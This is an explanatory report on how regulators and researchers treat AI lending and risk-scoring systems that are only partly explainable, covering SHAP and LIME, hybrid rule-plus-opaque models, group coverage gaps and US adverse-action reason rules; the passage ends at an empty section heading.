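# How regulators treat AI systems that are explainable for only some of their decisions

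## What partial explainability means and to whom explanations are owed

An AI system is partly explainable when the people who run it can explain only some of its outputs, or can explain all of them only up to a point. Suppose a lender's software rejects 1,000 loan applications in a month. A short list of rules (two missed payments in the past year, for example) decides 800 of them, and the lender can tell each applicant which rule applied. A large statistical model that weighs hundreds of facts at once decides the other 200, and nobody at the lender can follow how it reached those decisions. This software is a hybrid model, and its coverage is the share of cases that its readable part decides, here 80 per cent.

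If a lender can explain only four in five of its refusals, the law has to settle what the lender owes the remaining applicants. It might owe them the same kind of reasons as everyone else gets, which would mean not using the opaque model for refusals. It might instead owe them a rougher explanation, a second look by a member of staff, or only an assurance that somebody tested the model before the lender used it. The law also has to settle who can demand an explanation, whether explaining most decisions is enough, and what happens to the residual decisions, those that nobody can explain faithfully.

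In this example, the lender can fully explain some decisions and cannot explain others at all. A system can also be partially explainable when every applicant gets an explanation, but the explanation is incomplete or nobody can be sure that it matches what the model did. In other cases, the lender's data scientists can understand the explanation but the applicant cannot. Fixing one of these problems may create another. If the lender attaches an automatically generated reason to each of its 200 unexplained refusals, every decision has an explanation, but the lender may not know whether those reasons are true.

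The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, drafted principles for how AI systems should explain their outputs. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a system should give reasons for all its outputs, the reasons should correctly reflect the process that generated those outputs, and individual users should be able to understand the reasons.

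### Explanation and interpretability

Policy documents mostly use the term "explainability", while academic papers mostly use "interpretability". *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a Bank for International Settlements body that advises financial supervisors. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that output. An explanation, in this sense, is an account given to a person of why a system produced a particular output.

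An interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, is explainable on these definitions, because anyone can read the reason off the tree. An explainable model need not be interpretable, since someone may be able to describe why an opaque model, or black box, tends to refuse certain people without being able to trace the calculation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor asked whether a model is explainable may answer "yes, to a certain extent".

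Other bodies define explainability and interpretability differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, nearly reverses the two terms. There, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the result means to the user. ISO/IEC's specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) puts the whole subject under explainability and links the term to what "a given human audience" can comprehend. The choice of definition has practical effects. US banking agencies, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's principles require that affected people can understand how the outcome came about. A bank could therefore meet the agencies'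 definition with a technical file that its customers would not understand.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two reasons a model can be opaque. The calculation may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. A court can order the owner to disclose a secret model, but disclosure would not make an overly complicated one understandable.

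Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which cover a single output, from global explanations, which cover the model's overall behaviour. They observe that customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators want global ones. The two can differ. Income may matter most across all of a lender's decisions, for example, even though one applicant was refused because of a single unpaid bill. A good local explanation therefore doesn't justify a global one, since a description that fits the model closely for one applicant and similar cases may fit it badly for everyone else.

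### How the common methods work

An opaque model's decision is usually explained with a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision is made. The most common type, feature attribution, gives each fact about the applicant a number for how much it influenced the result.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, divides a prediction among the applicant's features as game theorists divide a joint payoff among players. Say a model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent and a particular applicant's at 30 per cent, and that she has a low income and two missed payments. Knowing only her income, one would expect the model to output 14 per cent; knowing only the missed payments, 20 per cent. If income comes first, it adds 4 points and the missed payments add 16. In the other order the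 missed payments add 10 and income adds 10. SHAP averages over the orders: 7 points for income, 13 for missed payments, which together with the starting 10 make exactly 30. In general, for a set of features $F$, with $v(S)$ the expected prediction once the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

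With twenty features, the sum for each feature covers more than half a million subsets. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore estimate it from a sample of subsets, and they fill in the features treated as unknown with values from other people's records.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the application, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates the opaque model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the applicant, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. For the same applicant, LIME might show that, among cases like hers, missed payments raise the predicted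 risk sharply and low income raises it a little.

Counterfactual statements describe what would have changed a decision, without explaining how the model works. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the standard example of a lender who refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. The statement holds every other fact constant and, ideally, names the smallest change that would have produced the better outcome. Several such statements can be true at once; the same applicant might also have got the loan on £30,000 with smaller debts. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering a range of statements, taking into account what the person can change.

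### Where the methods fail

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be inaccurate somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right for 90 percent of decisions, the user cannot tell which decisions are in the other 10 percent. The hybrid lender at least knows which 200 applicants' decisions it cannot explain. An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in American data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well even though the model never used race.

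The argument applies most strongly to attempts to imitate a whole model. A local explanation only has to match the model near one case, and according to Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME can estimate how well it does so and report the estimate to the user. They also concede that if the model is highly non-linear even near the applicant's case, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple form.

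SHAP scores can mislead even when computed exactly, because the problem can lie in SHAP's definition. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a decision tree with three features, in which fixing the first at its actual value guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the other two. Yet the exact SHAP score for that feature is zero, because learning its value raises or lowers the expected output depending on the order in which the features are revealed, and these changes cancel out. The two irrelevant features receive scores of 0.08 and −0.5. The tree is a constructed example and doesn't show how often lenders would meet this problem, but a lender that did would be telling an applicant that the one decisive fact had no effect on the decision.

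Instability in explanations is easier to observe. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same trained models and the same cases. In their leading example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. One run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important factors, while the next ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The runs differed only in the random sample that SHAP drew. The pattern recurred across several datasets and types of model. Summarising the sample into clusters made the rankings more stable, but the results could be far from those that the full data gave. Repeated runs are also slow, since one pass over 9,000 cases took about a day on a data-centre graphics processor.

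Explanations also vary when the model changes. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of Taiwanese credit card defaults, found that the strongest and weakest predictors kept their rank across models, but the ranks of other variables varied considerably. It urges extra scrutiny before lenders cite those other variables to customers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) treats as established that SHAP is sensitive to how features are represented, that LIME is sensitive to its own sampling, and that the methods disagree with one another. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that no accepted measure exists for deciding which of two conflicting explanations is correct.

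An explanation can also be plausible but misleading, sometimes by design. SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial cases, including some with combinations of facts that no real applicant has. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes that an adversary can exploit this with a model that behaves fairly on the artificial cases but discriminates among real applicants. Financial institutions are also trying out language models that turn SHAP values into sentences for call-centre staff and compliance officers. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns of a more ordinary risk here, that the sentences may read well without being faithful to the underlying model.

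Counterfactual statements are less prone to this problem, because anyone able to run the model can check them. But they are selective. A lender can truthfully say that a different income would have changed the result, while leaving out that a different postcode would have changed it too.

An accurate explanation can still mislead. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge five decisions by a simple credit algorithm, three of them wrongful refusals. Participants who saw only the data available to the algorithm judged 82 per cent of the decisions correctly. Those who also saw which facts counted and the exact rule scored 7 percentage points lower and felt more confident. They did worse when the algorithm's logic was flawed. For example, it refused an applicant with an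 income of £180,000 because it looked only at debt collections. Of those who saw only the data, 77 per cent challenged that refusal, but the figure was 18 points lower among those who saw the rule. The researchers suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule was sensible. Explanations that listed the relevant facts without the rule slightly helped participants spot errors caused by wrong data. The applicants were hypothetical and every participant received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show that giving no explanation would have been better.

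### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The person affected by a decision, such as a refused applicant, has the most obvious claim to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues list three uses for one: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. A single explanation rarely serves all three. An income target helps an applicant who plans to reapply, but one whose file contains another person's debts needs to see the data instead.

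A professional user needs an explanation before acting. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can check that list against medical knowledge and the patient's condition before accepting or rejecting the prediction. The explanation can be more technical than one for a patient, but it must address the specific case and reach the doctor before the decision is made.

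Courts use explanations to decide whether a decision was lawful, for example whether it discriminated, and who is liable for it. A judge may also be a user of an AI system, for example when consulting a risk score at a bail hearing. Rudin argues that a judge who can read the model behind the score can see what it omits, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and adjust for it. If the score is opaque, the judge may count that factor twice or not at all.

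Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks or other regulated firms, mostly want to understand the model as a whole so they can judge whether its outputs are appropriate and hold the firm accountable for them. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the Swiss financial supervisor looked at what drove an AI application's results and how it behaved under different conditions. Unlike a loan applicant, a supervisor can send specialists and ask for test records. Yet most existing explainability requirements do not distinguish between audiences, according to the same paper.

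These differences reflect two types of legal duty. An individual duty arises separately for each decision, such as a duty to give reasons to every refused applicant. A system-level duty applies to the system as a whole, such as a firm's duty to test, document or monitor it. If every refused applicant has a right to reasons, the lender has 1,000 duties that month, and performing 800 of them does not fulfil its duties to the other 200 people. If the law instead requires the lender to understand and control its model, the lender has one duty, and a supervisor can weigh its 80 per cent explanation rate alongside test results and safeguards.

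The amount of explanation either duty requires can vary. A statute might require a complete account of each refusal, the main reasons, or only notice that software played a part. A lender can also owe both duties at once to different people, and a validation report that satisfies its supervisor may contain nothing the lender could put in a letter to the fifth applicant.

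## How hybrid models divide decisions, and who gets the opaque ones

A lender that builds a hybrid model determines, before anyone applies, which applicants can get reasons for its decisions. The basic design comes from *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019). Wang and Lin supposed that a much simpler model might do as well as an opaque one on some cases, even where the opaque model is the most accurate overall. The simple model could then decide those cases, with little or no loss of accuracy, and the opaque model would decide the rest.

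### The parts of a hybrid model

The cases that the simple model takes over form the interpretable region, written $\Omega$. Inside it a simple model $h_s$ decides, and outside it an opaque model $h_c$ decides. A gate checks each new case $x$ and sends it to one or the other:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}h_s(x) & \text{if } x\in\Omega\\ h_c(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the simple model is a set of rules, it decides every case that meets a rule, and the rest go to the opaque model. Wang and Lin also built a version that calculates a weighted score for each case. A high score means yes, a low score means no, and the opaque model decides the cases in between.

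In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) present a short program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained it on the COMPAS data, a set of Florida court records named after a risk-scoring tool used in American courts. The program goes through the following steps in order and stops at the first that applies.

| Step | Condition | Prediction |
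|---|---|---|
| 1 | No prior crimes, aged 30 or over | Will not reoffend |
| 2 | More than five prior crimes, aged 24 to 30 | Will reoffend |
| 3 | One to three prior crimes, aged 30 or over | Will not reoffend |
| 4 | Everyone else | `else RandomForest()` |

The last line calls a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is too large for anyone to follow. A 35-year-old with no record gets a prediction at step 1 and can see why. A 22-year-old with no record and a 40-year-old with four prior crimes both go to the random forest.

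For a dataset $S$ of $n$ cases, coverage is the share that falls in the interpretable region:

$$C=\frac{|\Omega\cap S|}{n}.$$

Most of these papers call this figure "transparency". Coverage is 0 for a wholly opaque model and 1 for a wholly interpretable one. The three rules above cover 42.7 per cent of defendants. The hybrid predicts correctly 68.1 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the random forest alone.

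Coverage does not distinguish between favourable and unfavourable decisions. In the example, two of the three rules predict that the defendant will not reoffend. The third predicts reoffending for defendants aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes, so they are the only people who can read the reason for a bad prediction. The split is more lopsided in one of Wang and Lin's models, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its two rules cover 71.6 per cent of people, but both can only predict "no", so every "yes" comes from the opaque model.

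For a lender, which decisions the rules make could matter more than their overall coverage. Rules that could only approve applications might cover 80 per cent of decisions and still leave the lender with no reason to give for any refusal. If the rules made all the refusals and the opaque model only approved, the lender would have a reason for every refusal even at low coverage. Where the law requires reasons for refusals, as American credit law does, the relevant figure is the share of refusals made by the rules.

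### How much to defer

Sending more cases to the opaque model usually makes a hybrid more accurate and less explainable. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, write this trade-off in two ways. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of the whole hybrid and $U(f)=1-C$ the share of cases it defers to the opaque model. A designer can cap the share deferred at some level $t$, or put a price $\lambda$ on each deferral:

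$$\min_f R(f)\ \text{ subject to }\ U(f)\le t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_f\,\bigl[R(f)+\lambda\,U(f)\bigr].$$

Suppose 100 applicants give the same answers to a few simple questions. A rule that treats them all alike would get 20 of them wrong, and the opaque model would get 8 wrong. The hybrid adds a penalty to the error count for each applicant it defers to the opaque model. With a penalty of 0.05, deferring the group gives a total of 8 + 5 = 13, which is less than the rule's 20 errors, so the hybrid defers. With a penalty of 0.15, the total is 8 + 15 = 23, so the rule decides. The penalty represents how many extra errors the designer will accept for an explanation, and the designer has to choose it because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

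Wang and Lin used a penalty to influence coverage, the share of cases decided by readable rules. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) describes a method without a penalty or a cap. It produces one list of rules and lets the user choose how far down the list the opaque model takes over, so it looks for the list with the best balance of accuracy and coverage across all those stopping points. Ferry and colleagues found that neither method controlled coverage reliably. Repeated runs with the same settings produced quite different coverage, and on one dataset a small change in Wang and Lin's penalty moved it from zero to about half. Ferry and colleagues' own method searches for the best list of rules among those that reach a minimum coverage, and coverage on new cases came out very close to that minimum. A developer could use this method to build in a requirement,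 from a regulator or a bank's own policy, that readable rules decide at least 70 per cent of cases.

Ferry and colleagues also distinguish two orders in which developers can train the parts of a hybrid model. If developers train the opaque model first, they can choose rules that correct its known mistakes. They need only its outputs, so a lender could fit rules around a model whose supplier keeps its workings secret. If developers train the rules first, the opaque model can specialise in the harder cases that remain.

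How much accuracy a hybrid model loses by using rules depends on the data. In Wang and Lin's tests on a survey of young people's exposure to violence, two rules covered 80 per cent of cases and the hybrid predicted delinquency as accurately as the opaque model alone. In their tests predicting whether New York police would frisk a person they had stopped, accuracy fell steadily as the rules covered more cases. Ferry and colleagues used rules for about 70 per cent of cases in two sets of American census data without losing accuracy.

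Schwartz and colleagues extended the approach to decision trees in November 2026. They compared three ways of building a hybrid: an exhaustive search for the best tree, a method that accounts for deferral while growing the tree, and a conversion that lets the weakest branches of an ordinary tree defer to the opaque model. The three methods' average scores across 15 real datasets were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The researchers also proved that if the original tree is close to the best available and the opaque model is equally accurate everywhere, the conversion's error rate is at most 12.5 percentage points above that of the best possible hybrid tree. The first two methods did better than the conversion on artificial data where the opaque model was always right on half the cases and no better than chance on the other half. For most real data, though, an organisation could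 apparently build a competitive hybrid tree with standard software.

On average over the 15 datasets, raising the minimum coverage from 25 to 75 per cent cost between 1.4 and 2.1 points of accuracy, depending on the method. The average hides large differences:

| Task | Opaque model alone | Hybrid or tree |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting spam | 94.7% correct | 93.6% at 31% coverage; 83.9% at 76% coverage |
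| German loan applicants | 74.7% correct | 73.7% at full coverage |
| US home-equity credit | 73.0% correct | 71.7% at 82% coverage; 69.6% at full coverage |

The average over 15 datasets excludes the home-equity records because the exhaustive search ran out of memory on them. On the German data, a tree that decided every case was one percentage point less accurate than the opaque model, a difference of about three people in a test set of 300. A lender with data like that would struggle to justify any use of an opaque model. A lender with data like the home-equity records could make a better case, since the opaque part recovers some of the accuracy that the tree loses.

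Pan and colleagues asked 154 people to weigh transparency against accuracy and concluded that people will not use an interpretable model on its own if its performance drops too far.

Ferry and colleagues suggest that a developer might certify the readable part of the model as safe and have a committee of experts check the opaque decisions, which takes less time the more decisions the readable part covers. Wang and Lin suggest applying a post hoc explanation method to the opaque decisions, which would bring back the usual doubts about whether such explanations reflect how the model actually decided.

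These are proposals, and the results in these two papers and the two from 2026 come from research datasets. None of the four papers reports that any lender, hospital or court uses a hybrid model.

### Sufficient explanations

When a hybrid model's rules decide a case, they give a stronger kind of explanation than SHAP or LIME can. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, call such explanations "sufficient", meaning that any two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. If a lender's first rule refuses everyone with two missed payments in the past year, an applicant who hears that reason knows that everyone else with two missed payments in that period was refused too. Two applicants with the same top factors in a SHAP ranking may get different decisions. When a rule further down the list decides the case,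 the full explanation also includes the earlier rules whose conditions the applicant did not meet.

Sufficiency guarantees consistency but does not show whether a rule is fair or sensible. It also covers only the cases that the rules decide. Because the gate is readable, a lender can truthfully tell the remaining applicants why their cases went to the opaque model, but not why that model refused them.

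Schwartz and colleagues tested how often a hybrid model could give sufficient explanations when classifying images, which are much harder to describe in rules than loan applications. The task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. One neural network first estimated 112 features that a person would recognise, such as the colour of the bill. A decision tree then applied up to eight tests to those features and either identified the species or deferred to a second network that worked directly from the pixels. The hybrid gave sufficient explanations for 57 per cent of the data and was as accurate as an earlier design in which a neural network, rather than a tree, predicted the species from the features. For one pair of kingfishers, the first four tests gave the same results. The fifth, whether the back was grey, gave different results, and the tree identified one bird and deferred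 on the other.

The 57 per cent needs a qualification, because the tree uses features that a neural network has estimated, and nobody can follow how that network concluded that a bill was black. The researchers acknowledge that a path through the tree can misdescribe the bird and still end in the right species. The tree fully explains only the steps after the features have been estimated. A lender would have the same problem if its rules used a figure such as "estimated income stability" that came from an opaque model.

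### Who ends up outside the rules

The overall share of decisions made by the readable rules does not show which people are left to the opaque model. Suppose the rules decide 90 per cent of loan applications from group A and 65 per cent of those from group B. The opaque model then decides 10 per cent of applications from group A and 35 per cent of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
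|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Decided by readable rules | 5,400 | 2,600 | 8,000 |
| Decided by the opaque model | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Coverage | 90% | 65% | 80% |

The lender can accurately report 80 per cent coverage, but group B makes up 40 per cent of applicants and receives 70 per cent of the residual decisions. Its members are therefore three and a half times as likely as members of group A to get a decision that nobody can explain.

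Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, gave this gap a name and measured it. If $S_p$ is the set of people in group $p$, the group's coverage and the "interpretability coverage disparity" are

$$IC_p=\frac{|\Omega\cap S_p|}{|S_p|},\qquad ICD=\max_p IC_p-\min_p IC_p.$$

In the example, the disparity is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. It depends only on where the gate sends people, so a model could be equally accurate for both groups, approve both at the same rate, and still have a large disparity.

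The researchers tested four methods for building hybrids: one from Wang and Lin, one from Pan and colleagues, and two from Ferry and colleagues. They used the COMPAS records of 7,214 defendants, a census dataset on income and a larger one on employment, and compared groups by age, gender and race. They ran each method at ten settings chosen to produce a wide range of coverage. For each setting they trained one model on the original training data and 1,000 more on random resamples of it, which gave 10,010 models per method on each dataset. They then removed duplicates, sorted the models into four bands of coverage, and kept those whose accuracy was within about 1 per cent of the best in their band. With the remaining models, which a developer would have little reason to choose between, they measured how much coverage could differ between groups or for a single person.

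The share of cases decided by the rules differed between groups in nearly every setting. In several, the gap approached 1.0, meaning that the rules decided almost every case in one group and almost none in another. With Wang and Lin's method on the COMPAS data, the rules generally decided a smaller share of cases for African-American defendants than for the other racial groups. The researchers suspect complicated correlations between the facts in the data, the outcomes and group membership, but leave the causes to future work. The cause of an age gap can be obvious. Nobody under 24 meets any of the three published rules for predicting reoffending, so the random forest decides the case of every defendant aged 18 to 23.

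The gaps were usually widest when coverage was between 25 and 75 per cent, where both parts of the hybrid decide a substantial share of cases. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. In the two-group example, a hybrid with 60 per cent coverage could decide everyone in group A by rule and nobody in group B. At 80 per cent coverage the gap could be at most 50 points, and at 95 per cent at most 12.5. High coverage protects small groups much less. If a group makes up 5 per cent of applicants, a lender could report 95 per cent coverage and have no explanation for any of its decisions about that group.

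Individuals can also land outside the rules more or less by chance. Jabbar Zare and colleagues took the share of the near-equal models whose rules cover a given person, $ICF(x)$, and defined the arbitrariness of that person's assignment as

$$ICA(x)=1-2\,\bigl|ICF(x)-\tfrac12\bigr|.$$

If 950 of 1,000 models would decide a woman's case by rule, her arbitrariness score is 0.1, and her treatment hardly depends on which model the lender picked. If only 500 would, her score is 1, and whether she can learn why she was refused is close to a matter of chance. Arbitrariness was low when one part of the hybrid made nearly all the decisions, and substantially higher under all four methods when the two parts split the decisions more evenly.

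The study's limits make the sizes of these effects less certain. Nobody can list every hybrid model that performs about equally well, so the resampled sets only approximate the full range. The opaque part was always a random forest, and the researchers allowed five minutes for fitting each set of rules. A bank would probably spend longer and use richer data, which might narrow or widen the gaps. These limits matter less for the finding that equally accurate hybrids can treat groups very differently, since a sample of models is enough to establish it.

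### Closing the gap between groups

That finding also suggests that a developer can look for a model with a small gap among those that are about equally accurate. Jabbar Zare and colleagues added a limit on the gap to the two methods from Ferry and colleagues. Each time the search finds a better list of rules, the program computes the gap between groups and discards the list if the gap exceeds the limit, usually 5 percentage points. To run this check, the developer must know which group each person in the training data belongs to.

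The gaps shrank markedly, on new cases as well as on the training data. Accuracy barely changed and occasionally improved, while the lists of rules grew slightly longer at most. The predictions often became more even between groups too. One test used the COMPAS data, with gender as the protected attribute and coverage in the highest band. Tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 in that test also reduced the difference between men and women in the share of actual reoffenders that the model identified, from about 25 points to about 18. The researchers did not add the limit to Wang and Lin's method, which produced their main finding on race.

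Equalising coverage doesn't reduce the number of residual decisions. If the lender in the example kept its overall coverage at 80 per cent and narrowed the gap to 5 points, its rules would decide 82 per cent of cases in group A and 77 per cent in group B. Residual decisions would fall from 1,400 to 920 in group B and rise from 600 to 1,080 in group A. People also may not gain much from having their cases decided by the rules. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave the question of whether wider coverage improves understanding to future user studies, and in the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people who saw the rule behind a decision became worse at spotting mistakes in it.

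The limit had no clear effect on arbitrariness. A developer can compute the gap between groups for each list of rules during the search, but arbitrariness is a property of a whole set of models, so it can't be measured while training just one. Jabbar Zare and colleagues call reducing it an open problem. A lender could therefore treat groups A and B almost alike and still have no better reason to give an applicant for her unexplained refusal than that it happened to choose one list of rules over an equally accurate one.

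## American credit refusals: reasons for every applicant turned down

In 1976 the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statute against discrimination in lending, to give refused applicants a right to the specific reasons for the decision. The lender must give those reasons to each person it turns down, whichever part of its software made the decision. The reasons can be very brief, but much of the difficulty with opaque models is making sure those brief reasons are true.

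### The duty to give reasons

The right belongs to "each applicant against whom adverse action is taken". Adverse action means refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing credit arrangement, or refusing to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. It does not include refusing further credit to an existing customer who is in default or whose request would exceed a limit set earlier.

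A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it can either state its reasons in the same letter or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, and then answer within 30 days of her request. The second option saves some letters, but the lender still has to know its reasons for every refusal, because any refused applicant might ask.

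The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act to most lenders through Regulation B, which requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. Under the regulation, it is not enough for a lender to say that it followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender using an opaque model therefore cannot give only the easiest explanation, that the model scored the applicant too low.

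Some applicants do not automatically get their own written reasons. A business with revenues above $1 million must ask for its reasons in writing, joint applicants may receive a single notice, and a lender that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally. None of these exceptions depends on the type of model the lender uses. A lender that had enough data to decide must also give its real reasons and cannot simply call the application incomplete.

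The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender to notify an applicant when it refuses her credit based even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The notice must identify the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score the lender used and the key factors that lowered that score, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The notice helps the applicant check the data but doesn't give the lender's reasons for refusing her.

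The duty to disclose the factors behind a credit score is easy to confuse with the duty to give reasons for a refusal, because both can produce a short list of factors. Suppose an applicant's bureau score is low mainly because her credit history is short, but the lender's own model rejects her mainly because the loan is too large for her income. The short history belongs in the credit-reporting notice, and the loan amount and income belong in the statement of reasons. Under the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B (*Comment for 1002.9*), disclosing the factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. A lender that uses bureau scores in an opaque model therefore can't use the bureau's explanation of the score to explain its own decision.

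### What counts as a reason

The commentary requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a lender refuses someone on the basis of a scoring system, the reasons may refer only to factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reads these comments as requiring reasons to be accurate to the model itself. On that reading, a sensible reason for refusing an applicant is inadequate unless it led to the model's decision.

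The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Nor does it have to disclose weights, thresholds or what would have changed the result. It does not have to give a set number of reasons, although the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If the model penalised the age of the applicant's car, the lender must write "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

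A lender's explanation may leave out most of how the model works, but every refused applicant must get one.

A readable rule makes compliance simple. Under the commentary, a lender that automatically refuses anyone with a particular mark against them, such as a declared bankruptcy, must disclose that mark. A hybrid model's rule about two missed payments works in much the same way, and the lender can copy the reason from the rule.

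### Choosing the principal reasons

Scores are harder, because many factors contribute a little. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both designed for a scorecard that awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who passed narrowly, or with the average among all applicants. In either case it reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. If $p_i(x_i)$ is the number of points she received for factor $i$, and $\bar p_i$ is the average in the comparison group, her shortfall is

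$$d_i=\bar p_i-p_i(x_i).$$

Suppose the pass mark is 205 and an applicant scores 140:

| Factor | Her points | Narrow passers' average | Shortfall | All applicants' average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 60 | 20 | 75 | 35 |
| Card balances against limits | 30 | 65 | 35 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 35 | 10 | 57 | 32 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
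| Total | 140 | 210 | 70 | 242 | 102 |

A lender that reports two reasons and compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed would list card balances and missed payments. If it used all applicants as the comparison group, it would list missed payments and length of credit history, and omit card balances, the top factor in the first comparison. Listing three reasons would remove the difference in this example. The scorecard is completely transparent and the commentary allows both comparisons, so even with a readable model there may be no single correct list of principal reasons. Part of the ambiguity that people blame on opaque models comes from the choice of comparison group.

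The commentary also permits any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. Lenders can use this provision for machine learning models, but the fit is awkward because both described methods assume that each factor has its own points, which may not be true in a model that responds to combinations of facts.

Suppose a model refuses an applicant because she has a new job and wants a large loan, but would have approved her if only one of these were true. Neither fact has a fixed number of points, and an attribution method might split the responsibility equally between them. The lender would then list "length of employment" and "amount of credit requested" as its reasons. Both are accurate, and the commentary does not require the lender to explain how they interacted, but the applicant wouldn't learn that she would have been approved for a smaller loan.

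### From a model's output to a reason code

A reason code is a short standard phrase that a lender's software attaches to a factor or group of factors. To produce codes from a complex model, the software usually assigns each input a share of the applicant's score, discards the inputs that helped the applicant, ranks the rest and prints the phrases for the top few. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), many companies take the shares from SHAP or LIME. On a simple scorecard, SHAP gives the shortfalls in the table with the sign reversed, $\phi_i=-d_i$, if it fills in missing facts from the same comparison group. SHAP can therefore look like an extension of the commentary's methods, but the equivalence fails when factors interact.

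*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) examines how another way of dividing up a score relates to adverse action reasons. Gradient-boosted models, which are common in credit scoring, add together the outputs of many small decision trees.

Several choices in this process can change the reasons in the letter without changing the decision. A model may contain three related measures of card use, each of which lowers an applicant's score by 8 points, and one measure of missed payments that lowers it by 15. Missed payments come first if the software ranks the inputs separately, but card use comes first, with 24 points, if the software adds the card measures together before ranking. Grouping makes sense because it stops a lender from hiding an important factor by splitting it into several inputs, but someone has to decide which measures belong together.

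In a circular on adverse action notices, reproduced by Compliance Alliance, the CFPB took the position that overly broad or vague reasons do not comply with the law. It was particularly concerned with data not usually found in a credit file or application. For example, if a model refused someone because of her profession, the agency thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender saw profession as a guide to future earnings.

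### Tests of accuracy and consistency

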